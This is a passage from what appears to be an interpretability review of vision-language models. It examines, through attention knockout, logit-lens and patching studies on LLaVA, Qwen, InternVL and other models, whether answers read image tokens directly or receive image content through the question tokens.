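Liu and colleagues had also included GQA questions in LLaVA-1.5's training, which raised the 7B model's score on GQA from 51.4% to 62.0%. The GQA validation questions that Zhang and colleagues used were new to the model, but Hudson and Manning's program had generated them from the same patterns as the training questions. Liu and colleagues had also trained the model to answer with a single word or phrase when given a fixed instruction. OK-VQA and A-OKVQA don't avoid this problem, because both were in the training data as well. A model may rely on a different route for kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, or for answers longer than a word or two, but this experiment didn't test either case.

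All four of these models belong to the LLaVA family, and the result for the question link generalizes poorly beyond it. Salazar and colleagues blocked that link in every layer of three models. On one of their datasets, which uses real photographs to ask where one object is in relation to another, accuracy fell by 22.7 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B (from 55.2%) and by 3.4 points in InternVL3.5-4B (from 73.9%), but rose by 0.7 points in Qwen3-VL-4B (from 76.8%).

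Qwen still gave the right relation about as often as before when its answer position could not read any question tokens in any layer. The right answer depends on which object the question was about, since "left" becomes "right" if the two objects change places. The image positions can't have supplied this information, because they come before the question. The remaining route is through the template tokens between the question and the answer position, which Salazar and colleagues did not block.

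So in Qwen3-VL-4B these tokens must carry at least the content of the question. They may also carry image content, but Salazar and colleagues leave open whether that came through them or through the direct link. The LLaVA experiment has the same gap, because the word "Assistant" sits between the question and the final colon and is in neither of the groups that Zhang and colleagues blocked. If "Assistant" passes on some of the information in the question tokens, the drops from blocking the question understate how much LLaVA depends on those tokens.

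## Why do question tokens dominate in the middle layers?

Zhang and colleagues tested the second step of the question route by stopping LLaVA's answer position from attending to the question tokens. To test the first step, in which the question tokens take up image content, they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image tokens. They again did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

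### From the image to the question

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, the probability of the correct answer fell at two depths. With the window centred on one of layers 0 to 4, it fell by about 60% on average across the six question types, twice the largest drop from hiding the question from the answer position. It fell again with windows around layer 10, by about 21% on average in ChooseAttr, ChooseCat, ChooseRel and QueryAttr, and by less in CompareAttr and LogicalObj. These depths are approximate, since a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

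GQA's annotations include a box around each object, so Zhang and colleagues could separate the patches that show the objects in the question from the rest. Hiding the other patches from the question tokens accounted for most of the early drop, while hiding the object patches accounted for most of the drop near layer 10. For "Are the blinds up or down?", the patches that show the window would matter mainly around layer 10. They concluded that question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then the details that the question is about.

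A few image tokens have unusually long vectors and may hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch, which could have distorted the results. Leaving out these tokens, an average of 3.3 of the 576, did not change the pattern.

The early drop varies a lot between models. It is clearly smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B has only one visible drop, although the other patches still matter at lower layers than the object patches.

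### The early drop is probably not a transfer

Fan and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that question tokens take up a general impression of the picture in the earliest layers. They averaged the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B over four benchmarks. Hiding all image tokens from the text in the first layer lowered this average from 72.6 to 65.2, so early access to the image does matter. But hiding only the left half of the picture in the shallow layers left the average at 72.6, and hiding only the right half gave 72.4. If the text tokens were gathering an overall impression there, hiding half of the picture should have lowered the average noticeably.

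The single-token control also works over a wider range of layers. In layers 1 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the attention lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 57.18, but moving it onto a single token brought the score back to 61.51. The same patches also receive the most attention in these layers whatever the question is.

In the first layer, only image tokens can absorb this attention, because their value vectors are very different from those of text tokens. From layer 2 to layer 7, the system prompt can absorb it instead, with almost no loss (72.1).

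This doesn't completely rule out an early transfer. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy, which can miss changes in probability that are too small to change an answer. A single image token may also hold some content from the rest of the picture, because patches exchange information in the encoder. Still, most of the 60% is probably disturbance. The drop near layer 10 is better supported, because Fan and colleagues found that blocking seriously harms accuracy again from about layer 9, and the single-token control doesn't repair the damage there. Image content therefore seems to reach LLaVA's question tokens mainly from the start of the middle layers onward.

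### What "describe the image" comes to hold

Kaduri and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They asked it to describe 80 photographs and blocked the words of the description from attending to the image tokens in every layer. The description could then get image content only through the tokens of the request, whose wording was the same for every photograph. It still scored 0.4 for overlap with the objects in the original description, about half of the realistic maximum.

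The model still described the main objects but left out details or got them wrong. For a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, it still described a cat in a sink but no longer mentioned the tap, the toothpaste or the mouthwash. For a photograph of a person in military uniform, it still mentioned the sunglasses but described the white cap as black.

When the researchers did the reverse, hiding the image from the request while leaving it visible to the words of the description, the score fell to 0. The model either repeated "I'm sorry" or stated that it could not describe images. This result doesn't measure how much image content normally passes through the request, because the test also cut off the position that produces the first word. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image, request and generated words, so that position belongs to the request. The model had to produce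 its first word without getting anything from the image by any route, and an apology is a likely start when no image is available. All later words then followed an apology. The result does show that, after such a start, the later words' direct access to the image was not enough to produce a description.

The request also consists of about 60 tokens, far more than the words "describe the image" need, so most of them must be template tokens. The request's large share of attention and the score of 0.4 are therefore measured over the template tokens and question tokens together. Salazar and colleagues avoid this problem with noise-image patching by inserting only the states of the question tokens, which were enough to recover most answers about objects in real photographs.

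In another test, Kaduri and colleagues let the non-image tokens in InternVL2-76B read the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of its layers. Scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, about as high as this measure goes. The model evidently doesn't need to read the image in its first 20 layers, which fits Fan and colleagues' account of the early drop in LLaVA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger share of the layers mattered, from layer 4 to layer 20.

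### Question tokens come after the image

The best-tested explanation for the role of question tokens is that they come after the image and can therefore take in information from it. If this is why the answer depends on them, the dependence should disappear when the question comes before the image.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B with 250 yes/no questions. The researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text, in all 36 layers at once:

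| What the answer position can't read | Change in accuracy, image first (points) | Change in accuracy, question first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text of the same length | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The answer position depended on the tokens of whichever came second, the image or the question. These were the tokens that could hold information from both. When the image came second, its tokens could take up content from the question. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, and the logit lens decoded some patches as "ahead" and "chase" that it otherwise decoded as "boy" and "running".

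The changes are small in absolute terms. A loss of 5.6 points is 14 questions out of 250. But with the image first, the model answered only 58.8% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give about 50%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The order also changes two other things, one of which is distance. When the question comes first, hundreds of image tokens separate it from the answer position, whose attention to the question peaks at 0.068, compared with 0.148 when the image comes first. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* treats this weaker attention to a distant question as the main cause. Its evidence is that putting the question first lowered performance by 5 points with 64 image tokens and by 8 points with 324. But more image tokens also make the image sharper, which gives question tokens more content to take up, so this result fits both explanations. An image-first prompt with a long stretch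 of irrelevant text after the question would separate them, because the question tokens would hold image content and still be far from the answer.

The other reason is that models are trained mostly on prompts with the image first, and some perform badly with other orders. With the question first, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* also compared two prompts that each contained the same image and question twice. The prompt with the image first in each pair scored two points higher than the one with the question first.

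The loss from putting the question first can be very large. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two orders in three models on multiple-choice questions and found gaps of 6 to 26 points. On MMStar, a benchmark that is hard to answer without looking, InternVL2-8B scored 61.6% with the image first and 35.5% with the question first. It scored 29.2% with no image at all. When the question and its options could not read the image, the model therefore lost about four-fifths of what the image had been worth:

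(61.6 − 35.5) / (61.6 − 29.2) = 26.1 / 32.4 ≈ 0.81

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 19.0 points on the same benchmark, but a version that writes out its reasoning before answering lost only 7.2. The reasoning comes after both the image and the question, so its tokens can take in information from both. This may be why that version lost less, although the two versions also differ in their training.

Gemma-3-27B is an exception. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, it did equally well whether the question came before or after the image. When the question came first, its tokens can't have held any image content, so a model can learn to answer without image content in the question tokens. Gemma differs from the other four models in size, and unlike them it lets image tokens attend to later image tokens. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

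### Question tokens contain the request

The answer position can pick out the right part of the picture only after it has received the content of the question. The word "blinds" is a question token, so attention at that position can favour the window much earlier. Question tokens could therefore collect the relevant image information before the answer position can.

The evidence covers only part of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared patches and found that by about layer 10 the question tokens depend mostly on the patches the question is about. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA needs very few patches in the middle layers. When only the 5% that received the most attention were left visible there, the average score fell from 72.6 to 71.3. The content that question tokens take up also depends on the request. When Kaduri and colleagues kept only the stored states of the request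 "describe the image" and then asked yes/no questions, InternVL2-76B got 61% right, against 85% with the full image. None of these experiments shows that the answer position reads less of the image because the question tokens read it first, so that claim remains a conjecture.

Question tokens also take up image information beyond the answer to their own question. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) put up to 16 questions about one photograph into a single prompt and blocked the tokens of earlier questions from attending to the image. The tokens of the current question could still attend to both the image and the earlier questions.

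Accuracy on the current question fell in all 14 models tested, including recent Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. The overall loss was 1.77 points, ranging from 0.07 in Gemma-4-E4B to 4.05 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The loss grew with the number of earlier questions, from 1.06 points for questions 2–5 to 2.56 points for questions 11–16. The last token of the current question also put less of its attention on the part of the image that the question was about.

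Most of the earlier questions were about other parts of the scene, so their tokens must have held something more general than their own answers. Guo and colleagues blocked the link in one group of layers at a time and found that this reading takes place in the early to middle layers, 3 to 11 layers before attention to the right part of the picture becomes sharper. Question tokens may therefore hold some information that isn't the answer but helps later tokens find the right patches. The losses are small, so part of them could come from disturbed attention, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but that would not easily explain why the attention moves away from the right patches.

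### The last words of the question collect the rest

Some question tokens matter more than others. In "Are the blinds up or down?", the word "down" can receive information from the image and nearly the whole question, while "Are" can receive it only from the image and the fixed text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether late words have a special role by hiding different parts of the question from the answer position in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

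In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, where the options account for most of the drop, they come at the end of the question. The parts of the question had different effects:

- Hiding the correct option lowered the probability of the answer.
- Hiding the wrong option raised it.
- Hiding everything except the options lowered it only a little.

In ChooseRel, the options come in the middle of the question, as in "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" Hiding the correct option there did not lower the probability much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word order is the reason. The word "right" can't attend to "bed", which comes later, so it can't collect information from the whole question.

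Further knockouts suggest that, in question types with options, information moves from the rest of the question to the options in lower layers, then from the options to the answer position in higher layers. Near layer 10, the correct option in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat receives much more image information than the wrong option. In ChooseRel, most of the image information goes to the other words in the question.

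The contrast between the question types is real, but its cause is still a conjecture. ChooseRel differs from the other two in content as well as word order, and the model may handle spatial relations differently from materials or furniture. Moving the options to the end of the same questions ("Relative to the bed, is the door to the right or to the left?") would separate the effects of content and word order. Hiding the correct option may also hurt performance simply because the answer position can no longer copy the word.

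Late tokens could still have a special role in the question types without options. "In which part of the image is the dog?" ends with the object, yet the answer position depended less on the object words than on the rest of the question. The rest presumably includes the question mark, which comes after "dog" and could collect the content even though it has no meaning of its own.

### A habit from text

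The language model inside LLaVA learned to process text before it received any images, and it may still work the same way. Geva and colleagues found that when a text model processes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by", the early layers add related facts to the hidden state at the company's name, mainly through their feed-forward parts. The last position then extracts the fact it needs in later layers. Question tokens in a vision-language model could work similarly, with image content added to the information already in their hidden states.

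Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with detailed written captions. They gave these to Vicuna-13B, the language model LLaVA-1.5-13B was built from, and repeated the knockouts on two types of question. The answer position again depended on the question in the middle layers, as in LLaVA, so this part of the pattern doesn't require images.

But the answer position depended directly on the captions in the lower layers, while LLaVA's answer position hardly depended directly on the image in any layer. So the habit explains why the answer position draws on the question in the middle layers, but not why it depends so little on the image directly. The caption result calls for some caution, because hiding a long stretch of text in the early layers might disturb attention in the same way as hiding the image does.

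In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. In one task, the model had to count the bananas in either a picture of several objects or a list of words. For each version, they identified a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that is enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

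They then swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. At the question positions, the components from the text version worked almost as well for pictures as the original ones, and vice versa. Swapping components at the data positions (the picture or the list itself) seriously hurt performance. The model therefore seems to perform much the same operation at the question positions for both kinds of input, as the habit explanation predicts.

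Inheritance from text can't fully explain why question tokens dominate, though. After a correction for chance, the two circuits shared only about 12% of their components at the question positions, so the models do similar work with largely different components. And according to Nikankin and colleagues, Gemma-3's language model was trained on images from the start, so it had no text-only stage to inherit from.

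### When image tokens become readable

The transfer may wait until the middle layers because image tokens start out in a form that the early layers can't use. Several studies support this idea. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. From the shallow to the middle layers, its predictions of the object in a patch were no better than chance, and the right category emerged only from the middle to the deep layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image tokens gradually move closer to text tokens as they pass through the language model.

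Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens come to resemble the corresponding text only in later layers. To test whether this delay matters, they took the image tokens' states from later layers and put them back into earlier ones, which made the more text-like version available to the other tokens sooner. On average, this closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the picture and text versions of their tasks, so the delay lowers accuracy. They did not measure whether the image content then took a different route to the answer.

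*LatentLens* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It compares image tokens with the hidden states of text from every layer of the language model, instead of with the words in the output vocabulary. By this measure, image tokens are interpretable from the input onward, and they resemble text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. In a model that combined the language model Qwen2-7B with the image encoder SigLIP, image tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16.

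These findings are compatible because the two methods detect different things. The logit lens detects content only when the output matrix can turn it into a word. An image token may represent blinds in the form that the middle layers use long before the lens would produce "blinds". In that case, the image tokens are ready from the start, and the delay comes from the question tokens, which begin as isolated words and need several layers to reach a comparable form.

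*Process then Retrieve* proposes this explanation based on PaliGemma-3B, a small model with 18 layers. Text tokens changed sharply at layer 7 while image tokens stayed almost the same, and the final token's attention to the image peaked at layer 16. When the researchers replaced late text-token states with early ones, the output changed drastically, but doing the same to the image tokens had almost no effect. They conclude that image tokens barely change between those layers. But the model may have stopped using the image tokens by then, so replacing them would have no effect however much they had changed. The same early image states had a larger effect when the researchers inserted them in the middle layers.

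It is plausible that image information is not transferred until the text representations are ready for it, but this is still a conjecture. It also explains the timing of the transfer better than its destination, because the form of the image tokens would not prevent the answer position from reading them directly in the same middle layers.

### When the answer appears

The point at which the answer emerges is consistent with image information reaching it through the question tokens. When Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-13B's answer position, the probability of the correct word stayed near zero through the lower layers, then rose steeply around the middle of the model to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. This rise comes just after the layers in which the question tokens receive information from the image, and while the answer position is still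 receiving information from the question.

The answer word first appears in lower case. In later layers "down" fades and "Down" replaces it, so the model determines the content of the answer before its capitalization. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B skips the lower-case stage. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because it produces a line break before the answer, which makes a capital letter likely from the start.

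Gupta and Gandelsman's patching gives a similar depth for InternVL2-8B. They ran the model on the same questions with the image first and with the question first, then inserted the answer position's hidden state from the image-first run into the question-first run at the same layer. Inserting it before layer 17 rarely corrected a wrong answer. The correction rate jumped around layers 18 to 20, where most wrong answers were corrected, and changed little at later layers. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same kind of jump.

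Patching the answer position has to produce a jump at some depth, whichever route the model uses. So the jump need not mark where the question-first order fails, which is how Gupta and Gandelsman interpret it. It shows the depth by which the image-first run has brought the necessary content to the answer position, a little past the middle in this model.

When the question comes before the image, the answer position can settle on a word before the content of the question reaches it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* examined 150 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got right with the image first and wrong with the question first. In the question-first runs, the logit lens showed the model committing early to the wrong answer in 41% of cases, compared with 2% when the image came first. The way the questions were selected guarantees the question-first errors, but it doesn't explain how early they appear.

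## What is the evidence that the answer position reads the image directly?

The best evidence for the direct route comes from questions that ask a model to name an object or a colour without offering options. The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which pointed to the question route in LLaVA, included no such questions.

*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that attention at the answer position, in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, has a strong effect on the answer. This isn't enough to support the direct route, because that position attends to the question tokens as well as the image tokens, so we would expect the effect under either route.

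### Where the model finds a small object

Neo and colleagues first tested which image tokens LLaVA-1.5-7B needs to recognise an object. They chose simple photographs in which the object appeared once and covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. They dropped any photograph where the model still named the object after they hid it with noise, since the model could have guessed from the surroundings.

They then replaced some of the image tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 other pictures, and tested the model in three ways. It had to describe the image, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The last three columns give the percentage of right answers that became wrong:

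| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and a border two tokens wide | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Information about the object is therefore held in the tokens for the patches that show it and in the tokens around them. The adjacent tokens matter a lot, probably because the encoder mixes information between patches, so a patch of blanket next to a book also holds some information about the book.

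The first two tests probably used only about 39 of the 4,318 photographs that had passed the filters, since all their percentages for object tokens are multiples of 1/39. But LLaVA-Phi, a similar model built on a different language model, showed even larger losses. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens made 83%, 86% and 96% of its right answers wrong in the three tests.

This experiment locates the object's identity in particular image patches, but it doesn't show whether the answer position reads those patches directly or through the question tokens. The two routes are hard to separate here because the question tokens would have to get the identity from the same patches.

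### Hiding the object from the answer position

To separate them, Neo and colleagues left the image tokens unchanged and used attention knockout to stop the answer position from reading some of them. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B open questions about 100 photographs and started its reply with "It is a", so that the next word should be the object's name. The answer position was therefore the word "a".

The table gives performance relative to the undisturbed model, where 1.00 means no loss and 0 means that every answer became wrong:

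| Hidden from the answer position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and a border two tokens wide | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All image tokens except the object and adjacent ones | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

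The drop to 0.82 in layers 15 to 24 is good evidence for direct reading. Hiding an object's patches removes only image content, whereas hiding the question from the answer position removes several things at once. Disturbed attention probably didn't cause the drop, because hiding the other image tokens in the same layers left performance at 0.96, even though there are far more of them. LLaVA-Phi-3 also lost the most in the middle to late layers.

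The drop to 0.88 in the first ten layers is harder to interpret. Neo and colleagues suggest that the answer position takes in the wider scene in those layers. Fan and colleagues' later experiments suggest instead that the drop occurs because blocking nearly the whole image in the earliest layers leaves the model with too few tokens to attend to.

Two thirds of the performance survived even when the answer position couldn't read the object or the adjacent tokens in any layer. Replacing the same group of tokens had made 87% of the right answers to open questions wrong. If both percentages apply to the same questions, the difference is

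87% − 33% = 54%

So for roughly half of the answers, the model needed the object's patches, but the answer position didn't need to read them directly. The object's identity must have reached the answer position through other positions. The question tokens are the obvious candidates, but the template tokens and the words "It" and "is" also come after the image and could have passed on this information.

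LLaVA may use a copy of the image information elsewhere when the direct link is cut, so this doesn't mean that it normally uses the direct route only a third of the time. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since Salazar and colleagues found much smaller losses in accuracy on their questions when they hid the entire image from the answer position in the same model.

The image tokens become more word-like at around the depth where the knockout does the most damage. When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to patches of large objects in LLaVA-1.5, an average of 23.7% of them decoded to the object's name in the best layer, usually around layer 26. Patches of one sweater decoded to fragments of "diamond" and "cross", which described its pattern. The answer position could therefore read something close to the right word directly from the image tokens.

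But the model doesn't necessarily use every word that can be read from an image token. In a photograph of several apples, some background patches favoured number words, as if they held a count. Replacing those image tokens didn't change the model's description, and number words still appeared at those positions.

### Do the last image tokens hold a summary?

If the model first gathered the picture's content into a few image tokens, the answer position could read those and ignore the object's own patches. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) proposed something like this for LLaVA in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They studied questions that combine a picture with general knowledge, such as "Which city is this building located in?" about a photograph of the Space Needle.

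Basu and colleagues measured how much each image token contributes, through attention, to the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture ("this building"). Their measure is better than the attention weight alone because it also includes the content that the attention head copies. The contributions were largest in the first attention layer and came mainly from image tokens 540 to 576, roughly the bottom row and a half of the 24 by 24 grid. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the image content relevant to the question, but left testing this to later work.

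This explanation has two problems. Image tokens can't attend to the question, so they can't select the information relevant to it. At the first attention layer, the language model has not yet moved any information between positions, so any summary already in the last image tokens must come from the vision encoder.

Neo and colleagues tested the proposal by stopping the last row of image tokens from attending to the other image tokens. Performance stayed at 1.00 whether they blocked this attention in any one group of layers or in all layers at once. So, at least for naming objects, the language model does not depend on a summary that it builds up in the last row. It could still depend on a summary that the encoder put there, because the knockout only blocks attention inside the language model.

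Their replacement experiment is stronger evidence against that possibility. If the last row already held the identity of a book on a bed, replacing the tokens around the book would not have made 87% of the right answers wrong. The encoder might still put a summary there when a building fills most of the picture, as in many of Basu and colleagues' examples. Neo and colleagues used only small objects, so their results are weak evidence about such cases.

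Even if the summary existed, it would not be evidence for the direct route, because Basu and colleagues found that content then moves from the question tokens "this building" to the last position, mainly in layers 16 and 17.

### First which square, then its colour

Cui and colleagues found a different kind of evidence in their experiment with three coloured squares. When they patched Qwen2-VL-7B's answer position in layers 20 to 22, the answer changed from "red", the colour of the left-hand square, to "blue", the colour of the third square in the original picture. The inserted state specified the third square but not its colour, so "blue" must have come from the original picture. All five models they tested had layers where this happened, at slightly different depths.

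Once the model has selected the third square, it still has to retrieve that square's colour. The question tokens in the original run had processed a question about the left-hand square. If they held only the answer to that question, "red", then "blue" must have come from the image tokens. But Guo and colleagues found that question tokens can hold more than the answer to their own question, so these tokens might have held all three colours.

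A second experiment makes this less likely. Cui and colleagues divided the image tokens into vertical strips, each containing a square and the background above and below it. They then replaced the left and right strips with strips from another image. Each side kept the colour of its square but received the position information of the opposite side. The square on the left was still red, but its tokens now marked it as being on the right. When asked for the square on the left, the model answered "blue".

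Replacing the strips worked in any layer up to about layer 23. If the answer had relied on a list of squares and colours stored in the question tokens much earlier, changing the image tokens in layer 22 would not have affected it. The model must still have been using the image tokens at about the depth where the colour reaches the answer position. The colour could have passed through the question tokens only if it reached them and moved on to the answer position within a layer or two. With the squares on a diagonal, the replacement stopped working at about layer 20, which leaves slightly more layers for such a transfer.

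The direct look-up is plausible partly because the vision encoder has already labelled the image tokens by position when they enter the language model. Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a square's image tokens whether the square was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and it was almost perfect on new images. It also assigned the empty background patches above and below a square to that square's position, so the label is spread over the whole vertical strip.

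The model depends on these labels. Replacing only the squares' tokens, and not the background's, did not reliably change the answer. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information but kept the colours, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would give 33%. The language model built its own, weaker position information on the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20, which evidently made up for part of the loss.

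The labels also matter in ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-2B whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. Strengthening the labels in all image tokens, by the same amount for every photograph, corrected 43% of the model's mistakes, compared with 13% for adding a random vector.

Pixtral-12B is an exception. In that model, replacing the strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, so the language model seems to compute the positions itself. Pixtral-12B also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

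In most of these models, the tokens around a square carry both its position and its colour. An answer position that holds "third" could therefore use attention to find the tokens labelled "third" and copy their colour, without using the question tokens. But "third" may well come from the question tokens, since the model has to combine "left" or "right" with the position of the middle square, which the question names. Both routes would then contribute to the answer, with the question tokens supplying the position and the image tokens the colour. One could test whether the colour look-up is direct by inserting the "third square" state in layer 20 and blocking the answer position from reading the image in later layers. If the look-up is direct, the model should no longer answer "blue".

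### The blue banana

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what they have learned about the world, such as a blue banana. When asked the banana's colour, models sometimes answered "yellow", but their hidden states distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as well in those cases as when they answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the models encode the colour but don't always use it in their answers.

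In a patching experiment, they ran each model on the blue banana, replaced hidden states at a single layer with those from a run on a normal yellow banana, and counted how many of 100 answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one. Across nine models, replacing the states at all positions changed 60 to 84 answers. Replacing only those at the image tokens changed 51 to 84, only those at the text tokens 0 to 2, and only those at the answer position 0 or 1.

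| Model | All positions | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The apparent strength of this evidence for the direct route depends heavily on which layer is patched. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the answer position begins to favour "blue" over "yellow", and patched slightly before it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they patched layer 12, and the answer position began to favour "blue" at layer 13.5 on average. The corresponding layers were 18 and 19.8 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 19 and 21.2 in InternVL2-8B.

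At that depth, replacing the answer position should have no effect whichever route the information takes, because the colour has not reached that position yet. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last position, a standard method for text models, fails in vision-language models. This seems wrong, because Cui and colleagues used the same method on the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and also saw no effect in layer 18, but found that patching determined the answer from layer 23 onward.

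The large effect of the image tokens doesn't show which route the colour took either. It shows that the colour was still coming from the image tokens after the patched layer, but the colour could have passed through the question tokens before reaching the answer position.

The near-zero effect of the text tokens is more informative. If the question tokens were going to supply the colour, they should already have held it one or two layers before the answer position began to favour "blue", and replacing their states with ones from the yellow banana should have changed at least some answers. The question tokens could still have read the blue banana again after the patch, or picked up the colour only in later layers, since a small lead for "blue" doesn't mean that the transfer is complete. Patching each layer in turn would settle this, because if the colour travels through the question tokens,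 patching them should have a large effect at some layer. Salazar and colleagues did this for object naming in Qwen3-VL-4B and found no effect of the question tokens at any layer.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the text tokens can hold the colour without determining the answer. Replacing all positions changed 82 answers, but replacing the image tokens alone changed only 57. So in at least 25 cases, the model still gave the altered colour although all its image tokens came from the normal picture. The colour must already have reached positions outside the image. Yet replacing the text tokens alone changed nothing, because the image tokens still supplied the same colour. Either source was enough in these cases, but this redundancy had disappeared in the 72B model.

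Another flaw in the experiment is that it patches a yellow banana into a run on a blue one, and "yellow" is what the model would guess if it could not see the banana. A change to "yellow" therefore shows that the patch removed the blue, but not that the model read the new colour from the image tokens. Patching a blue banana into a run on a yellow one would be a better test, because the model would not guess "blue" without seeing the banana.

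### Which image tokens carry the content?

Where image information is stored depends on the kind of information. A small object's identity is stored in its own patches and the ones next to them, while its position is also spread across the background. Some image tokens also seem to hold the gist of the whole picture.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied image tokens that leave the encoder with unusually long vectors. LLaVA-1.5-7B typically has three to five of these per picture, and each receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token while the model writes its answer. When the researchers isolated these tokens and decoded them into words, the words mostly named the main subject, such as "cat" for pictures of cats. Other image tokens produced far fewer such words.

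Luo and colleagues then gave the language model either only the few long-vector tokens or only the others. The model did well on simple pictures with just the long-vector tokens, but on questions about details in complex pictures, it did better without them. This agrees with Neo and colleagues' finding that replacing such tokens hardly affects the recognition of small objects, which make up too little of a picture to be part of its gist.

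The attention these tokens receive is still weak evidence that the model reads them. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that ran the LLaVA knockouts) measured attention from the question tokens to visual sinks like those Kang and colleagues had found. In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of attention's output.

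To test whether the models need these sinks, the researchers changed the part of each sink's vector that attracts attention, without changing its content. The attention moved to a text token that acts as a sink in the language model, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The sinks had obscured which parts of the image the question tokens attended to. Before the change, the image token with the most attention never showed the object in question, but afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of the pictures, depending on the model.

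This doesn't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues, who distinguish sinks that come from the encoder from sinks that arise in the language model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues seem to have removed mostly sinks that arise in the language model, since InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks took 2% of the attention on the image in one and 24% in the other. Their questions were also about small details in large photographs, and Luo and colleagues found the gist of the picture unhelpful for such questions.

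Gemma-4 reads content from its attention sinks, the tokens that absorb spare attention. In most of its layers, each token can attend only to a limited stretch of the preceding text and image, so the question tokens can't attend to the text token that would normally be the sink. A few image tokens serve as sinks instead. They also carry content of ordinary size, and reducing the attention they attract noticeably changed the model's output.

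## Does the route depend on the task, the prompt and the picture?

The studies so far suggest that the task determines the route, but they also used different pictures and prompts. Salazar and colleagues therefore tested three tasks with one method on the same models, mainly Qwen3-VL-4B. They found that the route differed between tasks but also depended on the prompt and the picture.

### Three tasks in drawings and photographs

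Each task has its own kind of question:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- Relations: "Where is the red circle in relation to the blue square?"
- Localisation: "Where is the red circle in the image?"

The prompt then adds "Answer with a single word."

The drawings show coloured shapes on a white background, arranged on a three-by-three grid. Recognition and localisation drawings have one shape, in the middle of the top, bottom, left or right edge. The relation drawings add a second shape in the centre cell, and the question asks where the outer shape is in relation to it. Each task has 400 drawings, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly on all of them.

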